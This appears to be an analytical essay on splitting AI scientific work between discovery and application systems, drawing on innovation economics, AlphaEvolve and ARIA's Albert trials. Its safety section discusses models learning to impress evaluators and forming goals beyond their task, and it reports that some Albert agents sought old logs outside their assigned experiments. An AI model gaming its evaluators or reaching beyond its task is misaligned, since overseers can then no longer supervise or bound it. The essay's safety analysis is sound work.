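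In Google's survey, nearly half of the scientists used AI every day, and on average they reported saving almost seven hours a week, most of which they spent on more research. They also reported more insights from other fields, the kind of connection an application system would need to make. But they reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, a lot of time spent checking AI output, and a shift toward safer questions. These are scientists' own estimates in a study led by Google and its AI laboratory, so the exact number of hours saved is uncertain. The backlog is more believable, because a company that sells AI has little reason to exaggerate it.

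### Finding uses or testing them

The backlog suggests that ideas are now easier to find than opportunities to test them. The five discoveries give a more mixed answer:

| Discovery | Did people already know what it might be for? | How could they test a use? | Main obstacle so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNoME's crystals | Yes, in broad terms, such as batteries | Make the crystal and measure it | Far too many crystals to make |
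| AlphaFold's structures | Yes | Experiments on a particular protein, then trials for a drug | Slow later stages of drug development |
| CRISPR-like system | Only by analogy with CRISPR | Experiments in cells | Nobody knows its function |
| 3-SAT algorithm | Yes | A calculation | Too slow at any size a computer can store |
| Linear programming algorithm | Yes | A timed run on standard problems | Existing methods already work well |

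The crystals and the proteins mainly lack testing. The two algorithms are easy to test, but the results may have little practical value. The CRISPR-like system is the only discovery for which the main shortage is ideas about uses, and even there people need experiments before they can have good ones. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* notes that most recent AI discoveries have come in areas where checking is relatively fast.

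If the shortage is in testing, an application system would help more by ranking uses than by listing them. Suppose a laboratory can test 10 ideas a month, and AI raises the number it comes up with from 12 to 20. It still tests only 10, so its backlog grows by 10 a month instead of 2. If 5% of the ideas are good and the laboratory picks at random, it will find one good idea every two months on average. A ranking that doubled the share of good ideas among those tested would raise that to one a month, as would adding a second laboratory with the same capacity.

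AI could also make each test more informative. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) argues that even where physical experiments limit the speed of research, AI can compare earlier results with many hypotheses and help design the next experiment. If 1,000 hypotheses are rival explanations of the same thing and each experiment rules out half of those remaining, 10 experiments can be enough. This works less well for applications, which usually aren't rivals. Learning that a crystal works poorly in a battery doesn't show whether it would work well in a solar panel, so 1,000 unrelated uses could still need 1,000 tests.

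A backlog also contains only ideas that somebody has already had. Before Swanson connected fish oil with Raynaud's disease, no scientist would have listed that treatment as an untested hypothesis, although the evidence for it was in print. Google's survey therefore can't show how many uses people are missing. One way to estimate that number would be to run an application system on old results whose uses nobody has looked for, then test its best suggestions and an equal number chosen by experts.

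## What the split between universities and companies shows

People have used a version of the proposed arrangement for decades. American universities do most of the country's basic research, start-ups look for commercial uses, and large companies develop those uses into products. Economists have measured how well research results pass from universities to companies.

### Bush's case for separate basic research

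Vannevar Bush, who directed American research during the Second World War, made the best-known argument for the split in *Science, the Endless Frontier*, a 1945 report to the president. He argued that new products and medical treatments depend on a stock of basic knowledge. Nobody can predict which part of that stock will matter, because important discoveries often come from experiments with some other purpose. Companies add too little to the stock because they work toward set goals under commercial pressure. Bush therefore wanted the federal government to pay for basic research, mainly in universities, and to protect it from demands for quick results. He expected applied research to drive out basic research otherwise.

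The same worry is a reason to score the discovery system separately. But Bush argued for a protected budget, which doesn't require separate researchers.

The American research system grew up around what people later called the linear model, in which basic research leads to applied research and then to products. In *Science*, a White House report on research policy, Kratsios (2026) says that this model was a simplification even in 1945, and that discovery today is usually a loop in which industry and engineering also prompt basic research. This is a policymaker's judgement, not a measurement, but if it is right, the proposal's return signal should be required.

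### Pasteur's kind of research

The political scientist Donald Stokes made a deeper objection in *Pasteur's Quadrant* (1997). The linear model puts understanding and use at opposite ends of a line, so that research gets further from one as it approaches the other. Stokes treated them as two separate questions, which gives four kinds of research:

| | No particular use in mind | A use in mind |
|---|---|---|
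| Seeks basic understanding | Niels Bohr's model of the atom | Louis Pasteur's work on microbes |
| Doesn't seek basic understanding | Careful observation, such as a guide to birds | Thomas Edison's electric lighting |

In 1856 a manufacturer in Lille who made alcohol from beet juice asked Pasteur why some batches went sour. Pasteur found different microbes in the good and bad vats, and came to believe that living things cause fermentation. This research helped found microbiology and gave brewers and winemakers a way to stop their products spoiling. The manufacturer's problem gave Pasteur both a research question and failed batches to compare with good ones.

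In the proposal, the discovery system would do Bohr's kind of research and the application system would do Edison's, so neither would do Pasteur's. Reporting back to the discovery system only which results had proved useful would not fill this gap, because the manufacturer brought Pasteur an unexplained failure. The application system could supply similar problems by reporting cases where a result should have worked but didn't.

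Stokes argued mostly from examples, so his book can't establish how much good research resembles Pasteur's. Edison also fits his category less well than the table suggests. The economist Ashish Arora says in the Fuqua School of Business's *The New Architecture of American Innovation* that Edison's laboratory supported important scientific research, including work that eventually contributed to the transistor.

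### From papers to patents

Citations give a broader picture. In 2017 Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones linked 4.8 million US patents to 32 million research articles. Patents have to cite the earlier work they build on, which sometimes includes papers, so the two economists could count the steps between a paper and the nearest later patent:

```
patent  --cites-->  paper A  --cites-->  paper B  --cites-->  paper C
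                   distance 1           distance 2           distance 3
```

Of the papers with at least one citation, 80% connected to a later patent, while 61% of patents connected to an earlier paper. The linked papers and patents were typically two to four steps from the other group. Jones had not expected so many connections, according to Kellogg Insight.

The 80% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because citation networks branch quickly. If ten later papers cite each paper, then 110 papers lead back to it in one or two steps. Even if patents cited only 1% of papers, picked at random, there would be a 67% chance that a patent cited at least one of those 110. Citations cluster by field, which would lower the chance, but a long chain of citations is still weak evidence that a paper contributed anything to the invention at the end of it.

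The distances suggest that a result often becomes useful by first helping other researchers, whose own results are closer to a practical use. An application system that examined each result on its own could easily miss this indirect use, and might do better examining related results together.

Papers that patents cited directly tended to be more influential among scientists, and patents that cited papers directly were more influential among inventors. This fits Stokes's view that understanding and use can go together. It could also mean inventors are more likely to notice papers that are already famous.

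The delay between publication and use is usually long. Edwin Mansfield asked 76 large American companies about the products and processes they had introduced between 1975 and 1985. The companies estimated that without recent academic research, they would have developed 11% of the products and 9% of the processes much later or not at all. On average, they introduced these about seven years after the research. But Mansfield defined "recent" as within 15 years, so the survey left out longer delays.

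Medicine can be much slower. In 2003 Despina Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Evangelia Ntzani and John Ioannidis followed up 101 papers, published in leading basic science journals between 1979 and 1983, that had promised a clinical use. By 2002, 27 of these ideas had reached a published randomised trial and five had led to licensed treatments, only one of which was widely used. Because these papers all had a use in view, results without one would probably do worse. Developers would replace a discovery system many times before a return signal this slow arrived.

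### What companies lost when they cut back research

Large companies once did both basic research and the work of finding applications. General Electric, AT&T, DuPont and others ran laboratories that produced the transistor, nylon and the laser, and won Nobel Prizes for basic discoveries. *The Rise of Scientific Research in Corporate America* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2025) found that these companies invested most in fields where American universities were behind. NBER's *The Changing Structure of American Innovation* dates the heyday of these laboratories from the 1930s to the 1980s. Many leading companies have since closed theirs or moved them toward applications, although corporate research still flourishes in AI. According to Kratsios, companies still spend about $700 billion a year on research and development, more than triple what government and higher education spend combined.

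Arora thinks most companies had good reasons to withdraw. Universities had grown, so companies could get new science and trained scientists from them. Government purchases of advanced technology, which had helped pay for corporate research, were also falling, and rivals were benefiting more from what companies published. *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research* (Arora, Belenzon and Sheer, 2021) examined 800,000 corporate publications and the patents that cited them. Companies did more research when their own inventions used it and less when their rivals' inventions used it.

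One thing companies lost in the split was the ability to judge other people's science. Arora, Belenzon and colleagues found in *The Rise of Absorptive Research in Corporate America* that many companies had done research mainly to absorb outside discoveries and use them in their own inventions. Companies needed this research less as universities and start-ups began to commercialise discoveries themselves. But start-ups in fields such as advanced materials often need a large partner or buyer, and a company without its own researchers struggles to tell which start-ups have something promising.

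Companies also lost the mix of skills found in a large laboratory. Arora's example is Google's machine translation, which needed linguists, machine-learning experts, software engineers and the designers of a new type of chip. Arora finds it hard to imagine a start-up managing this.

In *The reorganization of the American innovation ecosystem and the challenge of translating science*, Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2025) measured how often patents cite scientific work. Citations to the most novel science fell, and the fall was correlated with large companies' withdrawal from research. Start-ups with venture capital filled the gap in the life sciences and information technology, but both large companies and start-ups neglected chemicals and materials. The correlation doesn't prove that the withdrawal caused the fall, since companies may have left fields where useful results were already harder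 to find.

Arora attributes the difference to feedback. A biotech start-up can show investors clear technical milestones, and a software company quickly finds out whether customers like its product. A company making carbon nanofibres has to solve different manufacturing problems for spacecraft and for aircraft parts, often before it knows which market will pay. Dividing the work between universities and companies therefore seems to work best where people can check progress along the way, much as reinforcement learning does. GNoME's crystals belong to one of the sectors where discoveries are hardest to turn into products.

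### What companies took from universities

Universities supply companies with papers, patents and trained people. *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2023) studied 3,372 American companies between 1980 and 2015 to separate the effects of these three. The researchers matched university papers and patents to each company by field. To measure the supply of trained people, they used a language model to find PhD dissertations whose text resembled the company's patents.

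An exciting new technology can increase research in universities and companies at the same time, so a simple comparison of the two would be misleading. The researchers therefore used only the changes in federal research budgets that they could predict from the party make-up of the congressional subcommittees that approve those budgets. These changes should have little to do with technology. They affected some companies more than others, depending on which agencies funded the science closest to each company's work.

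| One standard deviation more of | Company patents | Company scientific papers |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant university patents | −51% | −33% |
| Relevant PhD dissertations | +53% | +22% |
| Relevant university papers | No clear effect | No clear effect |

These percentages are the effects of very large changes. One standard deviation more university patents would take a company from the average to nearly triple the average, and for dissertations the increase is about two and a half times. The researchers also calculated the effects by extending the slope at the average in a straight line. If their fitted curve holds for changes this large, the effects on company patents are instead about −25% and +38%, so the directions of the effects are better established than their sizes.

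The negative effect of university patents doesn't mean that invention fell overall. Start-ups may have used the university inventions to compete with established companies, or the companies may have bought inventions instead of making their own.

The lack of response to papers is the most relevant finding for the handover. The researchers, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Is Science a Public Good?* (2024), explain that abstract ideas are hard to use until someone tailors them to a specific purpose. Companies often can't absorb an idea until they get it through a person who understands it or an object that embodies it. A new PhD can explain which parts of a method matter and adapt it when it fails, but most papers leave out much of the knowledge needed to do this.

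University research that ends up in papers still has value, because graduates learn from it and university inventions build on it. A paper's effect may also come too late for this method to detect. *The Effect of University Science on Corporate Innovation*, a later version by the same group, claims only that there is little "direct contemporaneous response on average". Companies in the life sciences and those near the technological frontier got more from university papers.

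Other economists have found larger benefits from public research, as Arora and colleagues acknowledge. Pierre Azoulay and colleagues estimated that each extra $10 million of medical research grants led to 2.3 more private patents. More than half of the resulting patents concerned a different disease from the one the grant was meant to address, which supports Bush's point about unexpected uses. In energy, Kyle Myers and Lauren Lanahan found that for every patent produced by recipients of government grants, others produced three more. These results are compatible with the finding about papers, because knowledge could reach start-ups or spread through people without passing directly from a journal to an established company.

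The decline of large companies is also in dispute. Braguinsky, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Mega Firms and New Technological Trajectories in the U.S.*, found that the largest companies' share of patents combining technologies in new ways fell until about 2000 but has since rebounded sharply. This shows that the largest companies still produce novel technology, but it doesn't refute the account of closed laboratories, because a company can patent new combinations without publishing basic research.

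### Which causes could affect AI systems

Nobody has measured these causes in a pair of AI systems, so any lesson for the proposal is an inference from human organisations. Most of the evidence about companies comes from one group of economists and one country.

The problem most likely to carry over to paired AI systems is that results arrive in a form the recipient can't use. A theorem or predicted crystal structure handed over alone would be like a paper without the graduate who could explain it. The discovery system could also provide the conditions under which a result holds, the methods that failed and the code needed to reproduce it. The application system might also need enough research skill to judge what it receives, as companies did.

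A discovery system could also choose questions without knowing about practical needs, as universities can, although the evidence for this is thinner. Pasteur's work shows that a practical problem can lead to basic discoveries, but none of these studies measures how much universities lose by not hearing about such problems. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) judge in their chapter *AI in Science* that AI has so far helped more with designing solutions than with generating questions. Information about practical needs might therefore be especially valuable to a discovery system.

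Too much attention to the user could also narrow the research. *A Quest for AI Knowledge* (Gans, 2025) presents a theoretical model in which scientists earn more when their results help people make decisions. Those people use an AI that fills gaps between known results. If researchers know a drug's effects at 10 and 50 milligrams, for example, the AI can predict the effect at 30 but not at 100. Scientists ignore the AI if it is weak. If it is moderately capable, they may choose less ambitious questions so that it can fill the gap between the old results and the new one. Only a very capable AI leads them to be more ambitious. Gans considers the cautious choice efficient. But a discovery system whose reward depended on what the application system could use might similarly avoid results that were beyond that system's current abilities.

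Careers should matter much less for AI systems. A company gets a graduate's skills only by hiring the graduate, but a developer can copy a trained model. Ownership need not be an obstacle either, if one developer runs both systems, because the application system is then not a rival. If different companies owned them, the owner of the discovery system would still have a reason to hold back results or invest less, because a rival could benefit from its research.

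AI could ease another human limit, slow reading. Bikard and Marx (2017), in *Bridging Academia and Industry*, tracked patent citations to about 10 million academic articles and found that companies use only a small fraction of academic discoveries, and that geographic hubs help the science reach them. An application system could read papers from everywhere, so a discovery's location would matter less. But hubs may also help because people there can show one another how a method works, and faster reading wouldn't replace that.

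## One system or two

Large companies once kept both jobs in one laboratory. An AI developer could do the same by giving both to one model, or could separate them to some degree. There are four main arrangements:

1. One model, one run. The model makes a discovery and goes straight on to look for uses, with everything it has written still in its context, the text it can read as it works.
2. One model, two roles. One copy makes the discovery and writes a report. Another copy of the same network receives the report and instructions to find uses.
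3. Two specialised versions. Developers start with one foundation model and train two copies of it with different rewards.
4. Two separately built models. Developers train two networks from the beginning, perhaps with different data and designs.

| Arrangement | Main extra cost | What the application side can't see | Can each job have its own reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, one run | A very long context | Nothing, but it may overlook things | Hardly, since both jobs share a run |
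| One model, two roles | Writing and reading the report | Whatever the report leaves out | Yes, but both rewards change the same network |
| Two specialised versions | A second round of later training | Whatever the report leaves out | Yes |
| Two separately built models | A second full training run | The same, and the models may use terms differently | Yes |

A long context requires a lot of computation because a standard language model compares each new token with all the earlier ones. Suppose the discovery takes a million tokens and the search for uses takes another 200,000. In a single run, the search needs about 220 billion comparisons. If a second copy starts from a 10,000-token report, its search needs about 22 billion. These comparisons are only part of the computation in running a model, so the total falls less than tenfold. Models also become less reliable as their context grows,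 a problem that *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (2025) calls "context rot".

### What a report leaves out

A report can't contain more information about the right answer than its writer had. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, express this with a standard result from information theory:

```
I(Y; C)  >=  I(Y; M)

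Y  =  the right answer
C  =  everything in the first agent's context
M  =  the message it passes on, which depends only on C
I  =  how much one thing reduces uncertainty about another
```

Suppose a new crystal would work in exactly one of two devices, with equal chances, and an incidental measurement in the discovery log shows which. A reader of the log can pick the right device, but someone who reads only a report that omits the measurement has to guess and will be right half the time. Tran and Kiela also found that single agents did better than groups of agents with the same budget of thinking tokens on questions that took several steps of reasoning.

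The inequality assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of a long context, which real models don't. It also covers only the information in that context. An application system that runs its own tests or searches a database of needs adds information that the discovery system never had. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) therefore weighs the drawbacks of a long context against those of passing work to another agent.

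Some of the loss comes from using words at all. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can convey at most about 17 bits per token. If it gives "stable" a probability of 51% and "unstable" 49%, it may write "stable", and the reader won't know how close the choice was. *Beyond tokens* (2026) describes methods that pass on a model's internal activity instead, which would preserve such near ties. This should be easiest between copies of one model, because separately built networks represent the same idea with different numbers. But people would need special tools to read internal activity, unlike a written report.

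### Reasons to keep the jobs apart

Using one reward for both basic research and finding applications can make the two goals compete. Suppose a model can pursue result X, which scores 0.9 for what it explains and 0.1 for practical use, or result Y, which scores 0.5 and 0.6. If the reward is the average of the two scores, X gets 0.50 and Y gets 0.55, so training favours Y. A separate discovery system rewarded only for explanation would favour X, and the application system could then look for uses of X.

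The jobs don't always compete, however. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that searches for better computer programs. It reports that scoring programs on several measures often improved results on the one measure the researchers cared about, perhaps because the search kept a wider variety of programs. This is only indirect evidence about training, because the search doesn't change the language model. Training a model on rubrics in one scientific field also improved its research plans in others, at least according to AI judges, so practice at one job might help with the other.

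Separate systems could also protect basic research from pressure for quick applications, since a developer that needs revenue will be tempted to shift a combined system toward products. But a combined system could get the same protection from a computing budget reserved for basic research, similar to the protected funding Vannevar Bush wanted for universities.

A third reason is control over access. A developer could let any scientist use the discovery system but allow only approved users to search for applications. This requires specialised versions or separate models, since anyone with access to a single model that performs both roles could ask it to perform either one. The discovery system must also be bad at finding applications. A specialised version of a general language model might not be, because it would still know a great deal about engineering and medicine from its original training.

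### When the discovery is also the application

In cryptography, controlling access to the application system may achieve very little. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published results it had found with AI about lattice cryptography. These encryption methods rely on hard problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions and are meant to withstand quantum computers. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) is a statement by a group of cryptographers, several of whom had received the results two weeks earlier. The main result is itself a new quantum attack on certain lattices with extra algebraic structure. Against the current US standards, it would need far more computation than earlier attacks, which were already well out of reach. Other results support the security of lattices without that structure. The group expects the attack to improve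 but recommends continuing the move to the new standards.

Anthropic and OpenAI restricted access to a separate set of findings. On 5 December, the companies announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet today (Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026). They had told the US government and decided not to publish their methods. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. The companies said the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and don't affect the new standards.

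A method for breaking a code is both a mathematical discovery and an application. If a discovery system produced one, restricting the application system would make little difference, because it would have hardly any work left to do. The companies restricted the findings themselves, which any of the four arrangements would allow.

Even the title of a sensitive result can be hard to keep secret. Before the lattice paper came out, a cryptocurrency executive posted a hash of its title, a short code that would later prove the executive had known the title. The hash also let others check their guesses. According to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quoted in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026), Michael DeBono used two AI models to guess plausible titles until one matched.

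Restricting the application system should help more when uses are hard to find. OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis was pure theory, but within about five weeks it had contributed to new attacks on structured lattices, according to CIRG. The result was public, so anyone could look for uses with other tools. Keeping a result secret works only until someone else discovers it. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing down research, because mathematical discoveries won't necessarily stay within one country or a few AI laboratories. Goldwasser is a leading cryptographer and co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

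A handover between the two systems gives people an obvious point to review a result before any system looks for uses. Developers could add a similar pause to a single system, but they would have to stop it from considering uses while it was still making the discovery.

### Would a system that only outputs science be safer?

Another safety argument for separation is that the discovery system could learn to produce good theories without learning to pursue their effects on the world. A chess program chooses strong moves but doesn't try to stop anyone from switching it off, because its training rewarded only what happened on the board. Defenders of the argument think a science system could be similar. If developers reward a theory for qualities such as accuracy, and not for what happens after people read it, predicting or steering those later events would take the system extra effort and earn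 no extra reward. The output could still change the world, as a design for a fusion reactor might, but the system would not have chosen it for that effect.

Critics reply that much of science depends on experiments. These require materials, instruments and repairs, so a system that runs them has to cause events in the real world. Developers could limit the system to theory and leave experiments to people, but that would make the system less useful even as it strengthened the original argument.

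The reward is also a problem because people usually judge scientific value partly by how useful or convincing a result seems, so a model could get more reward by learning what impresses them. That would make the model harder to supervise, even though its reward still depends only on the document and not on the document's later effects.

People often can't define success on a practical problem without describing a future state of the world. A rocket design is good if the rocket works when someone builds it, and a treatment is a cure if it makes patients well. A developer could reward success in a simulation instead, but the more realistic the simulation, the more the system would learn about acting in the real world. Critics add that a model trained on much of the internet has already learned about the world and might form goals that reach beyond its task. Defenders think this knowledge wouldn't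 produce such goals unless training rewarded them.

The argument is most convincing for mathematics, where a proof checker can check success without reference to people or the future. It is much weaker for biology. It also doesn't make the application system safer, because that system's success depends directly on what happens in the world.

### AlphaEvolve's work in mathematics and engineering

The main objection to separation is that practical needs suggest good research questions, as Stokes argued from Pasteur's work. For example, *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, 2026) describes using teams of AI agents to improve quantum algorithms for modelling fusion energy, chemistry and enzymes. The questions were theoretical, but they came from practical problems. A single system that knew about both the theory and the practical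 problems could make such connections without a return signal.

AlphaEvolve shows that one general system can at least do both kinds of work. A person gives it a starting program and a function that scores programs. The system then picks a program from its database, prompts a language model to change it, including other good programs in the prompt, and runs the new version and stores it with its score. Repeating this loop can produce a program very different from the original.

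Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and improved it on about 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices (grids) of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, compared with 64 for the schoolbook method. In 1969 Volker Strassen had found a method for 2 × 2 matrices that takes 7 multiplications instead of 8. Applying it twice gives 7 × 7 = 49 for 4 × 4 matrices, which nobody had improved on for complex numbers in 56 years.

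The same system also improved Google's own computing. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that one of the system's scheduling rules recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. The system also made an important kernel 23% faster, which cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), it did this using only measured running times, with no description of the hardware.

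But the faster kernel came from a better way to divide large matrices into pieces, not from the method with 48 multiplications, so AlphaEvolve didn't find a use for its own discovery. The mathematics and the engineering were separate searches with separate scores. AlphaEvolve is therefore closest to one model with two roles, though nothing passed between them.

Later work shows the same pattern. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) lists improved bounds for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of places. It also describes routes for the company FM Logistic that were 10.4% more efficient than its previous ones. These are theoretical and practical results on the same problem, but Google DeepMind doesn't report that either led to the other. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) concerns a number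 that describes how the amount of arithmetic needed to multiply matrices grows as they become enormous. The methods behind the best values of this number are far too slow for any real computer, so this was almost purely basic research.

People also identified every need and supplied every test. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) notes that the user typically provides the scoring function. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that when engineers used AlphaEvolve to speed up calculations on encrypted data, a programmer wrote the instructions, the first version of the code and the test. Google Cloud tells its customers to follow much the same steps. AlphaEvolve is therefore good evidence that one system can solve both kinds of problem once people have formulated them, but it provides little evidence about whether a system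 can choose a research question or notice a use.

### ARIA's two trials

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) tested one system, Albert, on tasks that resemble the two jobs more closely (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026, *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*). Albert divides its work among several roles. An Explorer makes the first observations. A Theorist proposes hypotheses and experiments, a Director chooses one, and a Technician carries it out. A Chronicler summarises the records when they get too long. Rowstron and Chadha kept these roles fixed and changed the language model behind them.

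In the first trial, Albert had to discover the rules of five virtual worlds. Each world had three to six instruments and about five rules. The rules differed from the laws of nature so that a model could not recall the answers. GPT-5.5 found all five rules in the chemistry world, while Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. Gemini 3.5 Flash found all the rules in a world of cause-and-effect relationships, where GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither found more than three of the five rules in physics, ecology or genetics.

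These scores are generous because Rowstron and Chadha ran each model three times in each world, kept the best result, and didn't subtract points for false rules. If a model had a one-in-three chance of finding each of five rules, it would average 1.7 rules per run, but its best run out of three would average about 2.5.

The second trial tested applied research. Albert had to combine 40 base compounds to make the best material it could, using noisy measurements. Each experiment after the first 15 reduced the score. Rowstron and Chadha ran each setup 50 times. When the models could write their own code, Gemini 3.1 found the best materials on average but used about 159 experiments, compared with 35 for GPT-5.4. Surprisingly, letting models write code or keep notes on strategy between runs did not automatically help much, because some put their effort into programs too large to finish.

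One system could therefore make progress on both jobs, but the trials were separate, so Albert never had to find a use for a rule it had discovered. The trials also didn't include a model trained for only one job. The two models' strengths differed between virtual chemistry and virtual causation as much as one would expect them to differ between basic and applied research. A developer wanting specialised systems might do better to divide the work by subject or by type of experiment.

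A more modest benefit of Albert's roles was that they made failures easier to trace. When Albert failed, Rowstron and Chadha could often tell whether the cause was a poor hypothesis, a bad choice of experiment, careless execution or information lost in a summary. A handover between two systems would have the same benefit.

In early runs, some agents looked for old logs from previous attempts. Rowstron and Chadha don't consider this cheating, since old logs are useful evidence, but they had to isolate the runs. The behaviour weakens the safety argument a little, because agents whose only task was to work out the rules of an artificial world still looked outside the experiments for anything that would help.

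### Specialised and general models

Whether specialised models do better than general ones depends on how narrow the task is. AlphaTensor, an earlier Google DeepMind system, worked only on matrix multiplication. For 4 × 4 matrices it beat Strassen's method only in binary arithmetic, where it needed 47 multiplications. AlphaEvolve, which wasn't designed for matrices, improved on Strassen's method in the more general case of complex numbers. But AlphaTensor used deep reinforcement learning and no language model, so the comparison doesn't show whether AlphaEvolve did better because it was more general.

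AlphaEvolve also specialises as it works, since each search produces a program for one problem. Wei compares this to overfitting, which is normally a fault because a model that has memorised its training examples does badly on new ones. In science, solving a single important problem can be enough. A general system that builds a specialised tool when it needs one gets much of the benefit of specialisation without a second model.

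Training for one task can still help a lot. He-Yueya and colleagues and Lin and colleagues each trained a small model that beat a leading general model at one task. But each task was only a narrow part of research, and neither result shows that a model trained for all of basic research would beat a general one.

*The case for specialization* (Le Dall, 2025) argues for going further and building specialist models from the beginning. Le Dall works at FirstPrinciples, which is developing an AI physicist. When developers give one language model several roles, each role inherits the same biases, including a tendency to sound confident and to please the user. If a discovery system overlooked a flaw in its result, an application system built from the same model might well overlook it too. Separately built models would be more likely to make different mistakes, though they would still share many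 mistakes if they were trained on similar text.

Le Dall offers no measurements and warns against too much specialisation, because physicists sometimes get ideas from other fields. For most developers, two specialised versions of one model would be a cheaper compromise. The two versions would share most of their knowledge, and the developer could still give each its own reward.

### Sending information back to discovery

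The return signal can work in three ways. It can be part of the reward, so training makes the discovery system more likely to produce useful kinds of results. It can determine how much computing power each line of research gets. Or it can be just information, such as a report that a material failed when it got wet, which the discovery system can read without any change to its reward.

A reward for usefulness favours quick uses. Developers often reduce the value of later rewards by a fixed factor for each year of delay. With a factor of 0.9, two results compare as follows:

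```
use worth 1.0 after 20 years:   1.0 × 0.9^20  =  0.12
use worth 0.2 after 1 year:     0.2 × 0.9^1   =  0.18
```

The first use is worth five times as much as the second but gets only two-thirds of the reward, so training would favour the second. A discount factor closer to 1 reverses the order. At 0.95 a year, the first use gets a reward of 0.36 and the second gets 0.19. The rewards are equal at a factor of about 0.92. A small change in the discount factor, which the developer has to choose, could therefore turn a system toward or away from long-term research.

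Even if future rewards are not discounted, nobody can train a model today on a reward that arrives in 20 years. By then it may also be impossible to tell which result deserves credit, because most papers connect to patents through a chain of other papers.

A developer could try to avoid the wait by training a second model on which past results led to uses. This model would estimate the eventual value of each new result, and the discovery system would receive that estimate immediately. If the estimates were accurate, the system could get full credit for a result whose use was 20 years away. But like a score for commercial potential, the estimates would favour results similar to those already in use. In Maxwell's time, the second model might have rated a better telegraph cable above his equations.

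Predicted usefulness can also turn basic research into applied research. Results X and Y from the earlier example show where this happens. Let w be the weight on practical use, from 0 to 1:

```
reward for X  =  0.9 × (1 - w)  +  0.1 × w
reward for Y  =  0.5 × (1 - w)  +  0.6 × w
```

The two results earn equal rewards when w is 0.44. Below that, training favours the result that explains more, and above it, training favours the more useful one. At the highest values of w, the system would be doing applied research, even if its developers called it a basic research system.

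Giving the discovery system only plain information avoids most of this problem. The system could investigate a reported failure, as Pasteur did with the spoiled vats, and earn the same reward as for any other question, whether or not somebody could sell the result.

### An experiment to compare the arrangements

Virtual worlds like ARIA's would allow a fair comparison. Researchers could give each world hidden rules and a set of practical problems that depend on them, such as making the hardest material those rules allow. They would know all the rules, so they could check both the discoveries and the uses quickly. The experiment could have five steps:

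1. Choose one starting model, and build the specialised versions from it. Train the separately built models on the same amount of data.
2. Give each of the four arrangements the same total computing budget and the same number of experiments in each world.
3. Let each arrangement look for the rules, then reveal the practical problems and ask for solutions.
4. Score every run, not just the best, with a penalty for false rules. Count correct rules and solved problems separately.
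5. Repeat the experiment with the practical problems visible from the start, and again with a return signal.

The computing budget has to include training as well as writing and reading the handover. Suppose each world gets 100 units of computing and training two specialised versions takes 2,000. If the versions work on 100 worlds, training uses 20 units per world and leaves 80. If they work on 1,000, it uses 2 and leaves 98. Specialisation could therefore hurt performance in a small experiment but improve it in widespread use, so the researchers should report results for several numbers of worlds.

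Varying the handover would help to explain the results. The application system could receive the usual report, the complete log or a correct list of rules written by the researchers. If it did well with the correct list but badly with the report, the problem would lie in the discovery or the handover, and testing it with the complete log would help to show which. If specialised versions beat one model with two roles when both received the same list, the likely reason would be their training. If showing the practical problems at the start led to more correct rules, that would support the view that practical needs lead to good research questions.

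The experiment would need about 390 independent runs for each arrangement to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of problems solved. ARIA's 50 runs per setup would be nearly enough to detect a rise from 50% to 75%. ARIA's trials also included a hand-written optimiser, and a similar baseline would show whether any of the AI arrangements was worth its cost.

A virtual world can't show whether people want a product or will pay for it, and its designers decide in advance which problems can be solved under its rules. The arrangements that do best there would therefore need a second test on new results from real science. Many laboratories already have more hypotheses than they can test, so this second test could begin with algorithms, whose uses can be tried out on a computer.
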